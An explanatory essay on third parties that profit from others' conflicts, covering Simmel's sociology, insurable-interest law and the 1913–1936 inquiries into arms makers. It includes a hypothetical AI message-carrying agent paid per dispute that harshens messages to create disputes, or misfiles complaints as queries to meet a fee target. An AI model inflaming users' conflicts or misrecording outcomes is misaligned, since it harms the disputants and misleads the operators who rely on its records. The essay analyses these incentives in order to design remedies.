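# When AI agents gain from conflict or harm among others

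## What it means to gain from other people's conflict

A conflict between two parties can be worth money to a third. A lawyer who bills by the hour earns more from a lawsuit that lasts two years than from one that settles in a week. A website that sells advertising earns more when its users stay up arguing. The lawyer may still settle quickly, and the website's owners may wish their users would calm down, but the gain gives them a reason to let the conflict continue. Companies now give this kind of work to AI agents, software that pursues a goal such as profit or user activity and writes its own messages. An agent that earns more when others fight may learn to let a fight continue, make it worse or start one.

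The disputants are the parties to a conflict, whether people, firms, states or AI agents. A beneficiary is an outsider that gains when the conflict continues or worsens. Someone might claim that a beneficiary gains from the conflict, that it made the conflict worse, or that it made the conflict worse because it gains. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. A contract or a set of accounts can show that the beneficiary gains. Showing that it made the conflict worse requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Showing that it did so because it gains requires knowing how it would have acted with nothing to gain. People who publicly accuse a beneficiary, such as an arms maker, often prove that it gains but leave the other two claims to inference.

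### Simmel's third party

In *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (published in English in 1902 and revised for a book in 1908), the German sociologist Georg Simmel examined how a group of two changes when a third member joins. The newcomer may mediate or arbitrate, which benefits the whole group, or may use the other two members' quarrel for private ends. Simmel called someone who gains this way the *tertius gaudens*, Latin for "the third who rejoices."

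Some of these third parties gain without doing anything. Two rivals hold each other in check, so an outsider gets something that one of them would otherwise have contested. In Simmel's account, English workers got their early protective laws partly because Tories wanted to spite Liberal manufacturers. Other third parties bargain, as when a small party in parliament sets hard terms because two large parties are evenly matched. The broadest example is the buying public, which gets better goods at lower prices because sellers compete for its business, and would lose that advantage as soon as the sellers formed a coalition.

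Simmel treated cases where the third party causes the quarrel in order to profit from it as a separate category, *divide et impera* (divide and rule). The government of Venice wanted the estates of nobles on the mainland, so it gave high titles to young or minor nobles there. The older families took offence, disturbances followed, and Venice confiscated the offenders' estates with every legal formality. The Incas split each conquered people into halves and put a magistrate over each. They gave the two magistrates slightly unequal ranks, close enough that neither would defer to the other.

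Simmel admitted that one cannot always separate profiting from a conflict from causing it in practice. One reason, found in the essay, is that the skilled instigator stays far from the fight and guides it "by merely invisible threads". A lack of visible involvement is therefore only weak evidence that someone did not cause a conflict, though it is not evidence that they did.

The essay also describes a proposed remedy, from a dispute among English trades over who had the right to do a given job. Shipbuilders fought with carpenters and masons with roofers, and an employer could press each trade by threatening to give the work to another. The proposal was to fix a wage for each kind of work in advance and then let the employer choose the trade. The trades might go on quarrelling, but the employer could no longer use the quarrel to lower wages. The essay was still relevant to economists a century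 later. Nooteboom (2006), in *Simmel's Treatise on the Triad (1908)*, objected that research on firms looked mostly at pairs, and that even studies of networks treated a network as a collection of pairs.

### What counts as a conflict

Simmel did not define "conflict" precisely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one party could do better without another doing worse. A setting is mixed-motive when the parties' aims differ but are not completely opposed, so that both could gain from some deal. The definition covers lawsuits and wars, and also a fishing fleet that depletes its own lake.

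In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), people played the seller of a basketball jersey, and a language model played a buyer who believed the wrong jersey had arrived. Buyer and seller had each posted a bad review of the other. Each side divided 100 points among the things it wanted. The buyer put 57 on a refund and 16 on removal of the seller's review. The average seller put about 39 on giving no refund and 30 on removal of the buyer's review. If the seller pays the refund and both reviews come down, the buyer scores 73 and the average seller about 30. If either walks away, both score zero. Walking away is a conflict in the strict sense, and 87 of the 164 disputes ended that way.

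Under this definition, haggling that only moves ten dollars from one party to the other is not a conflict, however rude the parties are, because one side's loss is the other's gain. A price war is a conflict because the sellers could all have earned more, even though their customers benefit from the lower prices. The definition covers only the welfare of the parties to the conflict, so gaining from other people's conflict is not necessarily wrong.

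### Objectives, rewards and agents

An AI agent's objective is what its developers train it, or its users instruct it, to maximise, such as profit, votes or clicks. Reward is the number that scores its behaviour during training, which adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A language model agent is a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that pursues a goal over many steps by sending messages and using tools. The AI mediator in the jersey dispute is a small example. One model read each new message and rated from one to ten how much the dispute needed an intervention. A rating above seven triggered a larger model, which wrote to the disputants.

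An agent can learn to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an agent that other researchers trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end, because it had learned to run right rather than to collect the coin. Similarly, a company that rewards an agent for profit cannot tell from the reward alone what the agent has learned to pursue, and an outsider cannot tell from reading the company's instructions.

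### When inflaming pays

Suppose that a beneficiary's return over a month is

R = w + bC(e) − k(e)

R is the return, in money or whatever else the objective counts, and w is the part of it that stays the same whatever the disputants do. C(e) is the amount of conflict, for instance the number of open disputes, when the beneficiary puts effort e into inflaming it. The stake in conflict, b, is how much the return rises with each further unit of conflict, and it can be zero or negative. k(e) is the cost of the effort, including expected penalties (the size of each penalty times the chance of incurring it).

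A little more effort raises conflict at the rate C′(e) and cost at the rate k′(e). Inflaming pays when

bC′(e) > k′(e)

With zero effort, the beneficiary still gains bC(0) from conflicts it did nothing to cause, like Simmel's idle third party. The inequality concerns only whether a little more effort would increase its return. As effort grows, easy provocations usually run out and complaints accumulate, so C′ falls, k′ rises, and the return peaks where the two sides of the inequality are equal.

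An agent's incentive to promote conflict depends on its stake multiplied by its influence. A speculator who has bet a fortune on a war breaking out has a very large b, but almost no speculator can start a war, so C′ is close to zero and the bet gives no practical reason to try. An agent that carries messages between angry people may earn very little from any one quarrel, but its wording affects the people who read it, and rewording a message takes it almost no effort. A related concept in AI research is the control incentive, which is present in a decision problem when an agent can raise its return by influencing a given variable.

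The disputants' losses enter R only if somebody includes them, and the same may be true of penalties. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal paper, quotes the remark that AI agents "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize", and suggests that they may lack the self-interest that lawyers and economists rely on when they design rewards and penalties. If so, a fine on the company belongs in the company's k(e), and enters the agent's k(e) only if the company responds by changing the agent's training or instructions.

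### An agent on a dispute platform

Imagine a platform where buyers and sellers settle complaints through an agent that carries their messages. The agent earns 100 a month plus 20 for each dispute, so it earns 200 in an ordinary month with 5 disputes. One month a buyer writes that a parcel came late, and the agent tells the seller that the buyer accuses him of ignoring the delivery date. The seller replies with an accusation of his own, and a complaint that would have been dropped becomes a sixth dispute. The agent earns 220 that month, while the buyer and seller each lose 50 in time and business. The agent's extra 20 comes from a step that costs other people 100, and it easily exceeds the agent's own costs as long as rewording a message is nearly free.

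Now change the contract, keeping the pay for an ordinary month at 200:

| Contract | Stake b | Return with 5 disputes | Return with 6 disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 plus 20 per dispute | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| Flat fee of 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 300 minus 20 per dispute | −20 | 200 | 180 |

Under the flat fee, the agent has no reason to make a message harsher, or to soften one if that takes any effort. The falling fee rewards softening, since each dispute avoided is worth 20, but it also rewards keeping complaints off the record. The agent gains by telling a buyer with a fair claim that the deadline has passed, or by filing a dispute as a "query", because the fee depends only on the disputes that the platform records.

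The platform could instead leave the contract alone and penalize sharpened messages. An expected penalty above 20 per message would be enough, but if auditors catch only one sharpened message in fifty, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed 1,000.

Nobody in the jersey experiment earned money from conflict. Hale and Gratch paid human mediators a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 when the parties agreed and none when they walked away, so the mediators had a negative stake in the conflict. The AI mediator had instructions to stay neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. The sellers' negative emotion, which another language model scored from zero to one, averaged 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages and 0.18 after. Human mediators did not significantly reduce it. Sellers and buyers walked away in 47.3% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human.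 Chance could easily produce differences of this size in groups of 50 to 59.

The experiment supports one part of the example, that an agent's wording can change the emotional tone of a dispute. Whether it changes how many disputes end badly remains open. The human mediators stood to gain from peace but had little success in bringing it about, and a party that gains from conflict might be just as unsuccessful at causing it. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for online flame wars, in which a language model first judges the fairness and emotional course of a conversation and then writes messages to calm it. An agent could use the same two skills to inflame a conversation, though neither team tested that.

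### Four degrees of involvement

An agent that benefits from a quarrel may do nothing more than let it continue. Showing this requires records that the agent had a means of calming the dispute, saw a need to use it, and sent nothing. For a mediator like the one in the jersey dispute, the records might show that it rated the need to step in at nine and then sent no message. Silence by itself proves little, because a good mediator also holds back and lets people settle things themselves.

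An agent that chooses which messages to pass on has more influence, even if it never alters a word. It can forward an insult and withhold an apology. This choice can affect whether people reach agreement. Harvard Law School's *Yale Law School’s Seminar in Private Law* (2016) describes eBay's finding that when angry users described their grievance in their own words, exchanges tended to start off hostile and agreement became less likely. An investigator would compare the messages the agent received with those it forwarded, to see whether hostile ones got through more often than they would under a neutral rule, such as forwarding everything in order of arrival.

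Sharper wording is easier to detect, as long as somebody keeps the originals and measures how the tone differs. But the measure can be more reliable for some emotions than for others. When Hale and Gratch checked their automatic emotion scores against human readers' judgements, the correlation was 0.58 for anger and close to zero for fear.

An agent provokes a quarrel only if there was none before. The records would have to show that the agent made the first hostile claim or set up the occasion for it, as Venice did with its titles. The comparison is hardest here because some people would have fallen out without the agent. The best evidence would come from randomly assigning some pairs of users to the agent and others to a plain message channel, and counting the quarrels in each group. That design would also show whether the milder kinds of involvement made things worse, which a sharpened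 message doesn't do if the seller shrugs it off.

### Worsening a conflict because one gains

None of this evidence shows why an agent acts as it does. Sharp wording may raise an agent's return, but the agent may write sharply for another reason, such as having learned from text full of sharp complaints. Under a test from Ward and colleagues, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it had that action also guaranteed the outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still have a reason to light the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, but not if he were certain to get the insurance money anyway. Bob therefore intended to get the money, and the loss of the car was a side effect.

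To test why the agent on the dispute platform writes sharply, one could guarantee the sixth dispute, so that the agent receives its 20 whatever it writes. If it goes back to plain wording, it was writing sharply to get the extra dispute. If it keeps writing sharply, the dispute was a side effect, like Alice's car. A simpler test is to set b to zero and see whether the wording changes. The disputants lose 50 each either way, but the right remedy depends on the agent's reason. A flat fee will stop an agent that inflames disputes to earn more, but it won't change one that picked up a bad style from its training text. That agent needs retraining or an editor.

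The test works on language models up to a point. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, and carried on when the user said "apple". The test gives a sensible result here. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, and refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. It probably refused because the added sentence made the request look more dangerous, but on a naive reading of the test, the refusal would mean that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Learning an agent's reasons by changing its situation requires a change that alters only the outcome in question, which is easier with a fee than with a conversation.

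### Collusion, and agents that fight for themselves

Collusion is almost the opposite of gaining from other people's conflict. Hammond and colleagues describe it as secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others, as when firms that should compete agree to keep prices high. A beneficiary of conflict gains because others do not get along, and it can act entirely alone. One scheme can involve both, however. Simmel described a manufacturer who makes a price agreement with the stronger of two rivals, waits until the weaker one is ruined, and then turns on the former ally.

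Most research on conflict among AI agents concerns the disputants themselves. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) predicts conflicts of interest when many agents with separate objectives compete for limited resources such as appointment slots. In a test that Hammond and colleagues report, groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, with no outsider provoking them. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how AI might cause large-scale suffering, lists causes of conflict between intelligent actors that all concern the disputants: uncertainty about the other side's resolve or strength, inability to make binding promises, misreading of the other's actions, clashing commitments, and a lack of any wish to agree or even a wish to harm.

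A beneficiary that carries messages between the disputants can strengthen several of those causes, for example by overstating each side's resolve or garbling a concession. Training the disputants to cooperate may make them harder to provoke, which lowers C′, but it does not change the stake b. One side of a dispute can also include both a disputant and a beneficiary. A lawyer who bills by the hour represents one disputant but earns more if the case drags on, and an AI agent that negotiates for a client under a similar contract would be in the same position.

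## 1745 to 1936: insurance on strangers' lives and the inquiries into arms makers

In the early eighteenth century, anyone in London could insure somebody else's ship. If the ship sank, the insurer paid, even though the policyholder had lost nothing. Such policies often contained the words "interest or no interest", which meant that the policyholder did not have to own any part of the ship or its cargo.

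The legal library i-law lists the abuses that followed. People gambled on ships, used the policies to carry on forbidden trades, and in some cases arranged for ships and cargoes to be lost. Most of the gamblers had no way to affect the voyages they bet on, but a captain or shipowner could have both a stake in a voyage and influence over it.

### Insurable interest

Parliament responded with the Marine Insurance Act 1745, whose opening survives in the Maryland State Archives' *An Act to regulate Insurance on Ships*. The Act made policies void and illegal if the holder had no interest in what was insured. Parliament applied the same idea to human lives in the *Life Assurance Act 1774*. Londoners had been buying policies on politicians and other public figures they had never met, and Parliament called this "a mischievous kind of gaming" in the preamble. Section 1 voids any insurance on a life,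 or on any other event, if the person who would collect has no interest in it. The policy has to name that person, who cannot recover more than the interest is worth. The 1774 Act leaves ships and goods to the earlier law.

An insurable interest is, roughly, a loss that the policyholder would suffer if the insured event happened. A shipowner has one in the ship, and a creditor has one in the life of a debtor whose debt might go unpaid if he died. When the event happens, the holder gains the insurer's payment minus this loss, leaving aside the premium, which the holder owes either way. A stranger who insures a merchant's life for £500 loses nothing by his death and so gains £500. A creditor with the same policy who would lose a £500 debt gains nothing. Since the Act limits the payment to the amount of the loss, the holder can at most break even from the death.

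If Parliament had relied on the laws against murder and fraud instead, a prosecutor would have had to show who sank a ship and why, when most of the evidence had sunk with it. Under the insurable interest rule, a court asks only whether the policyholder had something to lose. The insurer has a strong reason to raise the question, because it would otherwise have to pay. Nobody has to prove that the policyholder did anything, so the rule also covers ways of causing a loss that no lawmaker had thought to forbid. The drawback is that it voids the bets of people who could never have affected the outcome.

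The rule has gaps. An owner who persuades an insurer that a £4,000 ship is worth £5,000 gains £1,000 when it sinks. In *Dalby v India and London Life* (1854), an English court held that the buyer of a life policy needs an interest only at the time of purchase, so a creditor can keep the policy after the debtor repays the debt, and then stands to gain from the debtor's death. Insurers also often honoured void marine policies, because they lost customers if they refused to pay.

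Parliament made gambling on losses at sea an offence in 1909. The Act, as preserved in the Irish Statute Book, has a separate rule for people who work for a ship's owner. If one of them takes out a policy with the words "interest or no interest", that wording alone makes the contract a gamble. For everyone else, the test is whether they had, or honestly expected to have, a real interest. Parliament was stricter with the owner's employees because they include the crew, who are best placed to lose a ship. The same combination of a bet and some influence over its outcome appears in 2026 with AI agents that trade on events.

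An arms maker's stake in conflict is harder to remove because it comes from ordinary sales. A court can void an insurance policy on a stranger's life without taking away anything people need, but most governments want someone to make their guns. People who accused arms makers of stirring up conflict therefore had to argue about the companies' conduct and find evidence of it.

### DWM and the article for *Le Figaro*

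In April 1913 Karl Liebknecht, a Social Democratic member of the Reichstag, the German parliament, accused several arms makers of working against peace. One was Deutsche Waffen- und Munitionsfabriken (DWM), a Berlin firm that made rifles and machine guns. The socialist newspaper *Vorwärts* printed a letter from the firm to its agent in Paris, and a summary survives in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers. The firm asked the agent to do his utmost to get an enclosed article into *Le Figaro*, a leading French daily. According to the article, the French army had decided to speed up its supply of machine guns and to order twice as many.

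Liebknecht said DWM had made up the news so that German newspapers would repeat it as a report from France and alarm the German army into buying more machine guns from DWM. Later accounts usually date the letter to 1907, but the 1913 report puts the affair three years before the debate. The Spectator, a British weekly, called it "an old letter" and said it would surprise nobody who remembered how Bismarck had used the foreign press.

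The letter is good evidence that the firm tried to plant the story, but there is little sign that it succeeded. The subject index to the Reichstag's debates, in the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Rüstungsindustrie, Waffen- und Munitionsfabriken, Panzerplattenfabriken, Schiffsbauunternehmungen usw*, has an entry for a later sitting about the letter being sent to a Herr von Brandenstein and not being passed on to *Le Figaro*. The entry only records what a speaker said, and the speaker may have been repeating the firm's own defence. Still, nobody seems to have produced the printed article, which would have been easy to find if it existed. Papers Past's *Manufacturing a War Scare* reports that the Berlin *Morgenpost* nevertheless counted the industry's use of foreign newspapers to press Germany for more arms among the "established facts", although the letter shows only one firm trying to do so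 once.

Liebknecht's other main charge was that Krupp, the largest German arms maker, had bribed officials in Berlin for secret documents and rivals' bids. According to The Spectator (1913), the Prussian war minister admitted that officials had taken bribes but said they were only some corporals and a civil servant. This charge was the better proven, but it had little to do with conflict between states, because Krupp wanted to beat other German firms to orders the army was going to place anyway.

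The Reichstag voted for a commission on arms contracts, made up of some of its own members and outside experts. It rejected a Social Democratic motion for a commission of 21 members with a court's powers to examine witnesses, search premises and seize papers. The government then kept Liebknecht off the commission, according to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek index, and invited two other Social Democrats instead. Two decades later, most of what the public learned about American arms makers came from company files that senators had the power to demand.

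### Mulliner and the naval scare of 1909

H. H. Mulliner managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, a British firm that made heavy naval guns and their mountings. In May 1906 he warned the Admiralty, through a general at the War Office, that Krupp was greatly enlarging its works at Essen and had installed machinery that could only be meant for more heavy guns. Guns and their mountings took longer to make than a battleship's hull, so they limited how fast a country could build a fleet. If Britain answered Krupp's expansion with more ships, Mulliner's firm could expect orders.

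Early in 1909 the British government received reports that Germany had secretly ordered battleships ahead of its published programme. Officials had expected Germany to have 13 modern battleships and battle cruisers by spring 1912, but now thought it might have 17, or even 21, against Britain's 18. Crowds took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". After months of argument the cabinet agreed to a large building programme, but Germany did not accelerate its own as feared.

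Some people blamed Mulliner for the scare. *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, on the campaign site Arming All Sides, says he raised a false alarm because his factory was short of work, and so added to the momentum towards war. Seligmann's *Intelligence information and the 1909 naval scare* (2010) argues that the panic was not fabricated, based on what the Admiralty knew and when. Krupp did expand, by an average of 5.2 acres a year between 1903 and 1908, and let foreign officers tour the works. Rear-Admiral Jellicoe wrote in 1909 that the Admiralty had known of the extensions in 1905. Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, gave the date as early 1906, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *British Naval Affairs* (1909). Both dates are earlier than Mulliner's warning.

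The Admiralty also noticed that Mulliner had something to gain. Seligmann quotes a minute that Captain Henry Jackson, who was responsible for the navy's ships and equipment, wrote on Mulliner's letter: "A confirmation of this intelligence from an unprejudiced source is desirable." The naval attaché in Berlin, Commander Dumas, visited Essen in September 1906 and saw new construction everywhere, although his hosts denied any special expansion. He reported on it twice more in 1907. The navy was not relying on Mulliner's word, but his warning had some value because it added details about lathes, cranes and the tracks on which gun turrets turn.

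Mulliner had a real stake in naval orders. In July 1909 a member of Parliament complained that the Coventry works had received no orders for heavy gun mountings and that much of its plant stood idle, according to Hansard (1909), the official record of debates. Later that month McKenna said that the navy had asked the firm to tender for turrets but had given no order, according to another entry in Hansard (1909). Mulliner told his story to *The Times* only in August, about a week after the government committed itself to the extra battleships, so his public campaign cannot have caused that decision. It is also unclear whether he still stood to profit. A cable in Papers Past's *Imperial Defence* calls him the "late director" of the firm, while an online history, *Coventry Ordnance Works*, dates his replacement to February 1910.

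He had an interest in naval spending, and he gave the government largely accurate information that it already had. He may have done so to win orders or, as he maintained, out of patriotism, but his motive matters less because the scare would probably have happened without him. Critics of the arms industry continued to use cases like his. In March 1914 the Labour politician Philip Snowden told the House of Commons that an international ring of arms firms promoted war scares and that members of both main parties held shares in those firms, according to Papers Past's *The Navy Debate*.

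### Shearer at the Geneva naval conference

William B. Shearer was an American publicist who campaigned for a larger navy. In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to limit the number of smaller warships, especially cruisers. Three American shipbuilding companies hired Shearer to attend for $25,000. The conference failed. Two years later Shearer sued the companies for another $257,655, and the lawsuit revealed the arrangement, which they had kept quiet. Time's *National Affairs* reported that he claimed to have spent amounts "well up in six figures" to "break up" the conference.

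The companies admitted paying Shearer but denied hiring him to spread propaganda. In a letter published with Hoover's *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction* (1929), the president of Bethlehem Steel wrote that an executive had joined two other firms in hiring Shearer as an "observer", and that the propaganda was Shearer's own idea. The shipbuilders had also shared a $7,500 fee for his help in promoting an American merchant fleet. According to a report in Papers Past, Clinton Bardo, president of the New York Shipbuilding Corporation, told the Senate Naval Affairs Committee that the firms had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all and had not authorised him to enter the dispute over cruisers. The committee published its hearings, held from September 1929 to January 1930, as *Alleged activities at Geneva Conference* (1930).

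Nobody seriously disputed that Shearer had spread propaganda. Papers Past's *Naval Propaganda* records that Lord Bridgeman, First Lord of the Admiralty during the conference, accused him of "distributing violent attacks on Britain's policy and good faith". His employers' claim of ignorance is harder to accept, because Shearer had been a known propagandist for years, as Bethlehem's own president found out once he asked. Bethlehem and Shearer also disagreed about how the job ended. Bethlehem's president wrote that he had ordered it ended himself on learning what Shearer was. According to Papers Past's *Naval Propagandist*, Shearer testified that Bardo had told him that Secretary of State Kellogg had called Bethlehem in and told the company to get rid of him.

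The companies stood to lose money if the conference succeeded. The Senate committee that investigated arms makers in the 1930s found that the three largest yards held $53,744,000 in cruiser orders at the time, and that an agreement would have cut these substantially. If it had cancelled half of them, and the yards kept a tenth of the price as profit, they would have lost about $2.7 million. On those assumptions, a fee of $25,000 was worth paying if it raised the chance of failure by one percentage point. The fee is therefore poor evidence that Shearer affected the outcome, because a sensible company would have paid it even if he was almost certain to make no difference.

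Shearer's own boasts aren't much better as evidence, because he claimed the most when he was asking for money. Papers Past's *American Shipbuilders* describes a March 1929 letter to the president of Newport News Shipbuilding in which he also took credit for using a secret British document to influence the Senate's bill for fifteen new cruisers. He did not claim before the Senate committee to have broken up the conference. The British and American delegations disagreed about how many cruisers each country needed and how large their guns should be, which could have wrecked the talks on its own.

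President Hoover objected mainly to secrecy. He said that any American could campaign openly for a bigger navy, but that companies with a financial interest in warships should not secretly pay for propaganda or try to defeat the government's efforts to limit warships. Such a rule would have let the companies keep their financial interest while forbidding one way of acting on it.

### The Nye Committee's evidence

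In the early 1930s many Americans believed that arms makers had pushed the United States into the First World War. The usual name for them became "merchants of death", from the title of a bestselling 1934 book. That same year the Senate set up a special committee under Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota. Senate Resolution 206 let the committee summon witnesses and demand company papers, so it could read private correspondence between salesmen and managers. It held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses between September 1934 and February 1936, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The testimony and documents filled 39 volumes, according to the Boston Public Library.

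The committee investigated more than the war of 1917. Shorten's *International Bankers, Postwar Settlement, and the Progressive Party of 1924* argues that the committee concentrated on arms sales that fuelled wars in South America and on the rearmament of Germany. The letters the committee collected show how an arms agent could use a sale to one state to win an order from its rival.

The clearest example comes from China, where a central government in Nanking faced a rival government in Canton. An agent of the aircraft maker Boeing sold ten planes to Canton. He reported that Nanking was angry, but that its alarm at Canton's better equipment more than offset the anger, and he called the deal "quite a stimulant to the sale up here". The company replied that the Canton sale was worth making if only "for the effect it would have on the Nanking Government". The report of the Nye Committee (1936)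 describes the same pattern elsewhere. During a border dispute between Colombia and Peru, arms companies kept each country informed of what the other planned to buy. An agent for the gun maker Colt wrote that a salesman for the British firm Vickers had sold Peru a huge order and then boasted to the Peruvians that he would sell Chile twice as much.

When the Electric Boat Company was arranging finance for submarines for Peru, its president, Henry Carse, wrote that the weapons would not ensure victory over a stronger neighbour and would "tend more to bring conflict to a point", but the company sold them anyway. After Peru and Chile settled their dispute peacefully, a vice president of Electric Boat complained to a counterpart at Vickers about the "pernicious activities" of the State Department, which had slowed Peru's orders.

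These letters show different states of mind. Carse foresaw that the sale might help bring on a war, but he seems to have wanted the money and accepted the risk. By Ward and colleagues' test of intention, the conflict was a side effect, since he would still have wanted the sale if war had been certain or impossible. Boeing valued the Canton sale partly because it would frighten Nanking into buying, and that reason would have disappeared if Nanking's order had been guaranteed. So Boeing intended to escalate the arms race, though nothing in the letters suggests that it wanted the two governments to fight. The complaint from Electric Boat shows only that a manager regretted a peace.

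The committee also found attempts to influence public opinion. While Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill, the president of the Bath Iron Works, a shipyard in Maine, asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a story about a Japanese threat. The newspaper that first ran the story had already discredited its source. The publisher printed it prominently, and the shipyard's president thanked him. DWM had tried something similar with *Le Figaro*, but in Maine the story did appear. Before the Washington disarmament conference of 1922, an agent for the chemical company du Pont used a false name to write stories suggesting that Britain and France were building large poison gas factories.

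The companies also tried to block arms control. In 1924, while governments were discussing a treaty on the arms trade, Colt's Belgian licensee wrote of "lengthening the controversies" to "wear out the bodies occupied with this question." The committee found no record of any arms company supporting a proposal to limit arms, and found some companies opposing almost every such proposal.

The committee found that nearly all the American companies it investigated had at times, in effect, bribed foreign officials or their friends. It acknowledged that foreign competitors had partly set this standard and that some company heads apparently did not know what their agents were doing. A salesman for Federal Laboratories, which sold tear gas and other weapons, complained that in his line of work "a fellow has to wish for trouble to make a living."

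### Whether arms makers cause wars

The Nye Committee wrote that the evidence before it "does not show that wars have been started solely because of the activities" of arms makers and their agents. It added that wars "rarely have one single cause", but that it was dangerous to peace to leave "selfishly interested organizations" free to "goad and frighten nations into military activity". All seven members agreed to these findings.

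The committee set aside only the claim that arms makers were "solely" responsible for starting a war. Hardly anyone would make that claim, since border disputes, ambitious generals or frightened governments usually play a part too. The committee left open whether arms makers had made any particular war more likely, or by how much. It did write that some companies had "occasionally" had chances to intensify people's fears of their neighbours and had used them for profit.

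The sellers' letters are excellent evidence of what agents tried to do, since the writers did not expect senators to read them, but they could not settle the matter. An agent who earns a commission, or hopes to keep his job, has a reason to tell head office that he influenced a government. Agents also went where trouble already was. Countries buy more weapons when they feel threatened, and those purchases frighten their neighbours, so finding a salesman near a crisis doesn't show whether he or the crisis came first.

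The South American cases show how hard it is to tell whether arms sales caused a war. Chile bought a fleet from Vickers after the First World War, which caused agitation in Brazil, Argentina and Peru. The American government withdrew an offer of destroyers to Peru because it feared the sale might encourage a war. But Chile and Peru settled their dispute without a war in 1929, despite the submarines. Bolivia and Paraguay did fight, from 1932 to 1935, over territory they had disputed for decades. An agent could press Bolivia to buy machine guns by warning that Paraguay would otherwise get them, but this doesn't show that the countries would have stayed at peace without him.

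The Nye committee found ample evidence of profit from the First World War but little support for the idea of a conspiracy to bring the United States into it, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Profits were enormous because governments were buying so many arms. Grant's *Between Depression and Disarmament*, a history of the arms business between the wars, reports that French industry was making 971 artillery pieces a month by the end of the war. The committee lost its funding in early 1936, after Nye accused the late President Wilson of having withheld information from Congress, according to *Merchants of Death*, part of the United States Senate's own history.

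### The Royal Commission on the private manufacture of arms

At almost the same time, Britain held its own inquiry. In February 1935 the government appointed a Royal Commission under Sir John Bankes, a retired judge, to consider whether banning private arms making and creating a state monopoly would be practicable and desirable. Unlike the Senate, the commission could not compel companies to hand over their papers, so it relied more on voluntary witnesses, including critics of the industry. It held 22 public sessions and re-examined Mulliner's case. The National Archives holds its 117 files.

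The commission unanimously recommended more state control (Arming All Sides, *The Arms Trade on Trial*, 2014). It also rejected a state monopoly, as Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for defence coordination, stressed when a member of the Commons asked him to take over the industry (Hansard, 1936). According to a press report from just before the findings were published (Papers Past), the commission did not think private manufacture had led to great abuse, and it expected nationalisation to drag arms into party politics. Anderson's *The Ghost of Sir Richard Scott's Inquiry* instead emphasises the commission's criticism of the government's lax control of arms sales abroad.

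The Americans were more divided about ownership. Four members of the Nye Committee, including Nye, wanted the government to take over the arms industry, and three preferred stricter supervision, according to an April 1936 report in Papers Past. The case for nationalisation resembles the case for insurable interest. If no private firm profits from arms sales, none has a reason to frighten customers into buying, and nobody has to catch sales agents doing it.

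The committee's findings weaken the case for nationalisation. The War Department encouraged sales of modern weapons abroad to keep American factories in business and available for the next war. US naval missions to Brazil and Peru helped American arms makers considerably. Government departments had their own reasons to want arms orders, and a state factory would have needed foreign customers between wars just as a private one did. Nationalisation would have taken the profit away from shareholders but left officials with some of the same interest in arms sales.

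### Embargoes and licences

Congress took a narrower approach in August 1935, when it passed a Neutrality Act that stopped exports of arms to countries at war and set up a National Munitions Control Board. Arms makers had to register and obtain a licence for each export. The board's first annual report covered the year to the end of November 1936, and a copy went to the League of Nations, according to a League document in the National Library of Scotland. Congress renewed and widened the law in 1937.

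The embargo worked a little like the insurable interest rule. Once a war began, an American company could no longer sell weapons to either side, so it had less to gain from the war. But the law did not cover sales to countries still at peace, and most of the sales in the committee's letters were made in peacetime. A sales agent could still frighten Peru with news of Chile's orders, and had a new reason to hurry if he thought war was coming. The embargo also left out oil, copper and steel. In 1936, while American companies were selling large amounts of these to Italy during its invasion of Ethiopia, Congress defeated an attempt to hold such exports to normal levels.

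Enforcement was also a problem. Congress had effectively banned arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay in 1934, two years into their war. A grand jury charged companies in the Curtiss-Wright aircraft group with breaking the ban, but a lower court held the ban unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in December 1936. The Secretary of State also announced that some companies had failed to register under the new law.

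In Britain, the government published a reply to the commission's recommendations, Command Paper 5451, though the campaigners at Arming All Sides regard the recommendations as buried. Hansard's *Private Trading in Arms* shows that when a member of Parliament asked about one recommendation in 1938, a minister referred him to that reply.

### Attempts and their effects

Later historians have placed much of the responsibility on governments rather than arms makers. Seligmann shows that, in 1909, Admiralty officials had their own sources and doubted Mulliner from the start. The historian Nicholas Lambert suspects that the Admiralty worried less about Germany than it claimed, and exploited public fear to get a larger budget. Seligmann rejects that view for 1909. If Lambert were right, the scare would have benefited the navy rather than a gun maker, and nationalising the Coventry works would have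 made no difference.

The historians' criticism applies to the claim that arms makers caused wars, not to most of the evidence about their conduct. DWM did write the letter, the shipbuilders did pay Shearer, the man from Bath Iron Works did get his war scare into print, and Boeing did hope that one sale in China would lead to another. In each case the beneficiary had a clear stake, and in the DWM and Boeing letters it is close to being the stated reason. Mulliner is the weakest of the famous examples, because what he said about Krupp was largely true.

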